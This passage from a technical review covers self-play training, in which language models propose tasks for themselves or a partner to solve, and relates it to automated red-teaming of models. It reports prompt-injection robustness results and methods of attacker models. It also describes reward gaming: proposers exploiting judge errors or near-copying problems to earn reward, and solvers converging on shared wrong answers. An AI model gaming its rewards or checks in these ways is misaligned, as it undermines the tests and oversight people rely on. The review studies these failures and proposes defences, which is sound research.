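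OpenAI also withheld some kinds of attack and task from GPT-5.6's training, including all agentic coding tasks, and kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. It had become more robust to attacks it had never seen, but it still failed against them far more often than against direct injections, where its failure rate was 0.05%.

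## Language models that propose their own tasks

In GPT-Red's training, the attacker and its targets both learned, but the people who built the environments chose which failures to look for. The proposer can learn too, as Alice did in the robot experiments. The clearest recent evidence on trained proposers comes from language models that write mathematics and programming problems for themselves or a partner to solve.

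### The proposer-solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model as both proposer and solver, without any problems written by people, and many later systems build on this design. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. The computer runs the program, rejects the task if the program fails, and otherwise records the output. As the solver, the model sees part of this record, such as the program and the input, and must work out the missing part. The computer also checks the answer by running code, so the loop needs no judge model.

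The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If r is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − r when r is between 0 and 1, and 0 when r is exactly 0 or 1.

This formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves. But if the solver makes only a few attempts, they will usually all fail on such a task, and the proposer then gets nothing. With n independent attempts and a true success rate p, the proposer's expected reward is

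(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

| True success rate | Expected reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver completes about a quarter of the time. Other systems aim for a different difficulty. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use software tools and gives the full difficulty reward over a range of success rates around 50%, because a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to aim at a single value.

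The two main models in *Absolute Zero* practised only on coding tasks, yet their average scores on mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The loop can clearly improve a solver, though it can also fail badly. These gains alone don't establish how much training the proposer contributed.

### What happens without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied why such training often collapses. They varied the proposer's reward, the solver's reward and a filter on the proposed tasks. The filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, every readable proposal enters the training data.

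The solver is rewarded either for a correct answer or for agreement, which is the share of matching answers among its 16 answers to a task. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The researchers measured that rate by comparing the solver's answers with either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed.

They ran seven configurations on two tasks. One was to predict what a Python program prints, and the other used a tiny language of 15 operators in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the first task and 53% on the second.

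| Filter | Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

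On the Python task, the outcome depended on the filter, regardless of the rewards. Rewarding agreement fails because wrong answers can also agree. If 12 of 16 answers are the same wrong number and the other four are correct, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.75 and each correct one gets 0.25. Training makes the wrong answer more common until all 16 match, at which point the reward is at its maximum and the solver has nothing left to learn from.

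Rewarding correctness failed for a different reason. The training data filled up with programs whose printed output was ambiguous or changed between runs, for example because it depended on a random ordering. A solver cannot reliably predict such output, so these programs look difficult and can earn the proposer a high reward. The tiny language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for correctness in it stayed near their starting level without a filter. A filter is therefore less important when the environment guarantees that every task has one definite answer.

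Pu and colleagues also report that a better-informed proposer can speed up collapse. Among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer used real outputs collapsed in fewer steps. They report no repeat runs, so the difference in speed could be chance, but they suggest that clean, well-formed programs made it easier for the solver's answers to converge on the same mistake. In the tiny language, however, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with the more accurate solver (38% against 18%). They call the collapse irreversible, but they did not test whether a collapsed run would recover if the filter were restored.

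In a further experiment, they let a fixed share of the faulty programs through the filter. At 5%, agreement and correctness had already begun to diverge on the training tasks, while accuracy on the Python test barely changed (66.8%, compared with 67.4% under the strict filter). Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%. An average over a wider mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value, so developers who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

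The proposer became unproductive late in training despite the strict filter. Fewer than 1% of its proposals were then entering the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored tasks.

### Problems that only look different

A proposer can pass a validity filter by writing the same valid task repeatedly. R-Zero, an earlier system for mathematics, therefore penalizes a problem if many others in the same batch share its wording. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training while real repetition increased. They had GPT-4o compare each new problem with the three most similar problems from earlier rounds. The share of new problems it judged equivalent to at least one of these rose from 71% to 84%.

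The penalty missed this repetition for two reasons. R-Zero compared problems only within a batch, so its proposer could repeat problems from earlier rounds. It also compared problems by their wording, so it could treat a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even though both need the same algebra. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell back to 42.9% by the fifth.

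R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier problems and penalizes new ones that are similar to them. To compare skills instead of wording, it has another model turn each problem into a short program that solves it, then compares embeddings of the programs. The solver also practises on some stored problems so that it does not forget old skills. The share of problems equivalent to an earlier one fell from 59% to 53%, and the mathematics score reached 52.6% after five rounds. Removing the memory system reduced that score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of skills reduced it by 2.1 points.

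Attackers can satisfy a diversity reward in the same way. The curiosity-driven attacker of 2024 had a memory like R-Diverse's, but it compared texts rather than skills. Comparing skills would be harder for attacks, because no short program captures why a prompt makes a model fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not extend to tasks that are hard to express formally.

In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) measured the breadth of the proposed problems more directly. A single model alternates between teacher and student, starting from the question "What is 1+1?" The system treats the student's most common answer as correct. The teacher gets a higher reward for problems of moderate difficulty, for those that need longer solutions, and for those whose embeddings are far from those of all earlier problems.

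Removing the reward for distance reduced the number of different mathematical concepts in the problems from 5,914 to 3,328, and the student's average score on mathematics from 29.6% to 26.8%. The teacher labels each of its problems with up to three concepts, so if the count relies on those labels, different names for one idea may inflate it. The lower test scores are independent evidence that the extra variety was useful.

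### Training the proposer or leaving it alone

Kwan and colleagues also tested whether the teacher needed training by training only the student and keeping the teacher in its initial state. The average mathematics score was 25.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.6%. The problems also varied much more in difficulty. The student's success rate averaged 64.6% with a spread of 17.4 points, compared with 72.2% and 4.5 points when both roles learned.

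This comparison isolates the effect of training the proposer better than most. Training the teacher added 3.7 points, but 2.7 of those disappeared when it trained without the diversity reward, so most of the benefit depended on rewarding variety. Acikgoz and colleagues similarly report that a fixed generator failed to sustain improvement. Because generic instructions led to repetitive tasks, they also have a user specify how often to draw each subject area and how many tools a task should involve, and the generator writes a task to fit.

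*CompassPlay* (2026) reports a less favourable result for proposers rewarded only for difficulty. It used Absolute Zero's coding setup to compare training both the proposer and the solver with training only the solver.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Both, proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Both, proposer rewarded by CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

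Training the proposer for difficulty added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics. The solver-only version was run once, while the other trained versions were run three times. Its proposer still changed as the solver learned, because both roles shared one set of weights. That may explain why it did so much better than OpenSIR's fixed teacher.

CompassPlay rewards the proposer for tasks that should move the solver towards a chosen set of reference problems. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the proposed task, g, and one for the reference problems, g_ref. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

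(g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

If g_ref is (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) scores 0.6 and a task with gradient (1, 0) scores 1. Without dividing by the length of the task's gradient, the first would score 3 and the second 1, although only the second points in the same direction as g_ref. The reference set for the coding experiment was 32 mathematics problems with solutions. The proposer rewarded for difficulty had no such information, which may explain some of CompassPlay's lead on mathematics.

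A second experiment measured coverage, the number of theorems proved out of 3,323 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one for practice. The reference gradient came from the proof of the original theorem, so the proposer could easily score well by copying that theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the rate below 0.5% from the 60th round onwards.

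After 150 rounds, the solver trained with the corrected reward had proved 2,031 theorems (61.1%), compared with 2,010 (60.5%) for the solver whose proposer was rewarded for difficulty. It reached the other solver's final total with 40% less computing time. Each method was run only once, so a difference of 21 theorems is weak evidence that the corrected reward increases coverage. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

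The solver attempted every unproved theorem on the list in each round, so the proposer affected coverage only by giving the solver practice. An attacker's proposer would affect coverage more directly, because testing might never reach a failure that the proposer does not suggest.

### When the tasks are failures to cause

Adversarial testing differs most in how results are judged. Python can run a program again to check its result, but a model often has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that most studies use tasks with checkable answers. They also tested nine judge models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. Writing criteria for each goal, as OpenAI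 did in 2024, should therefore help but would still leave many errors.

A trained proposer could learn to propose goals that trigger those errors. Suppose a target never fails in a certain way, but the judge wrongly reports that failure in 5% of attempts. With eight attempts per goal, Absolute Zero's reward for proposing it would average 0.95 − 0.95^8, or about 0.29. A real failure that the attacker causes 90% of the time would average only 0.10. The reward for an impossible goal would be highest if the judge erred in about a quarter of attempts.

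The filter that Pu and colleagues used would not fully solve this problem. Asking the judge twice would remove goals on which its two verdicts differ, but would keep those it consistently gets wrong. The filter transfers better to settings where software can determine what happened.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid the judge altogether. Their proposer writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question without the hint. The proposer's reward is the average, over the words or word parts in that answer, of

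log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint).

If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the model sees the hint, that word contributes 1.6. A large average means the hint would have changed the answer considerably. The reward also needed penalties for long hints and repeated questions, because the proposer could otherwise exploit it. A tester could use the same measure to see how far an attack shifts a target's reply, but would still need a judge to decide whether the new reply was a failure.

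Rewards based on difficulty also give no credit for a failure that the attacker can always cause, although developers may need to fix that failure most urgently. Weighting the reward by severity would not help, because it would still be zero. The tester can keep such failures in an archive and let the proposer move on to other tasks.

A goal that the attacker never reaches also earns no reward. This rule is reasonable in mathematics, because very hard problems are often faulty. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum success rate for a rewarded problem from 50% to 10%, the share of problems whose reference answer matched GPT-5's fell from 71% to 42%, and the student learned less. In adversarial testing, an unreached goal may also be faulty, like the altered goals in Nvidia's experiments, but it may instead describe one of the rare, serious failures that a curriculum tends to miss.

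### Attackers with separate goal-setters

Most language-model attackers take their goals from a list or a fixed model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both the attacker and the target, but draws the attacker's goals from a dataset. *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (2024) uses a model to expand existing harmful requests into new ones that use similar words but have different meanings. It tunes this model on examples its developers wrote and does not update it during the attack rounds.

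The financial-services attacker built by Liu and colleagues comes closer to the proposer-solver loop. In each round, the attacker makes 12 attempts at each of four generated goals. Early goals are detailed, and less specific ones become available as the attacker succeeds. This is an automatic curriculum, but the paper describes training only for the attacker. The judge also counted some failed attempts as successes, which could advance the curriculum too early.

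In driving tests, *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses one language model to write collision scenarios and a stronger one to revise the search when new collisions stop appearing. The paper attributes some of the collisions found to the stronger model, but its experiments do not isolate that model's effect.

Some attackers train an upper level by reinforcement learning, but that level chooses how to attack rather than which failure to test for. Auto-RT works this way, as does *There are Levels to It* (2025), which describes the same arrangement as Belaire and colleagues' conversational attacker. *CART* learns which kinds of failure to test next, but it can only choose from categories that people have listed.

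Prompting alone may also make a proposer more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 ordinary requests under various conditions and estimated the effective number of different kinds. Without examples, the highest estimate they report is 12.0. Prompting with a whole dataset of example requests raised it to 29.1. They did not test attack goals, but any comparison with a trained proposer should include a prompted one given a wide range of examples.

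A limited search found no language-model attacker that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose new failures to target, though one may exist. PAIRED's trained teacher is a precedent outside language models. For language models, the evidence that a trained proposer widens the attacker's search is indirect. It comes mainly from mathematics and code, where checking an answer is much easier than judging a failure.
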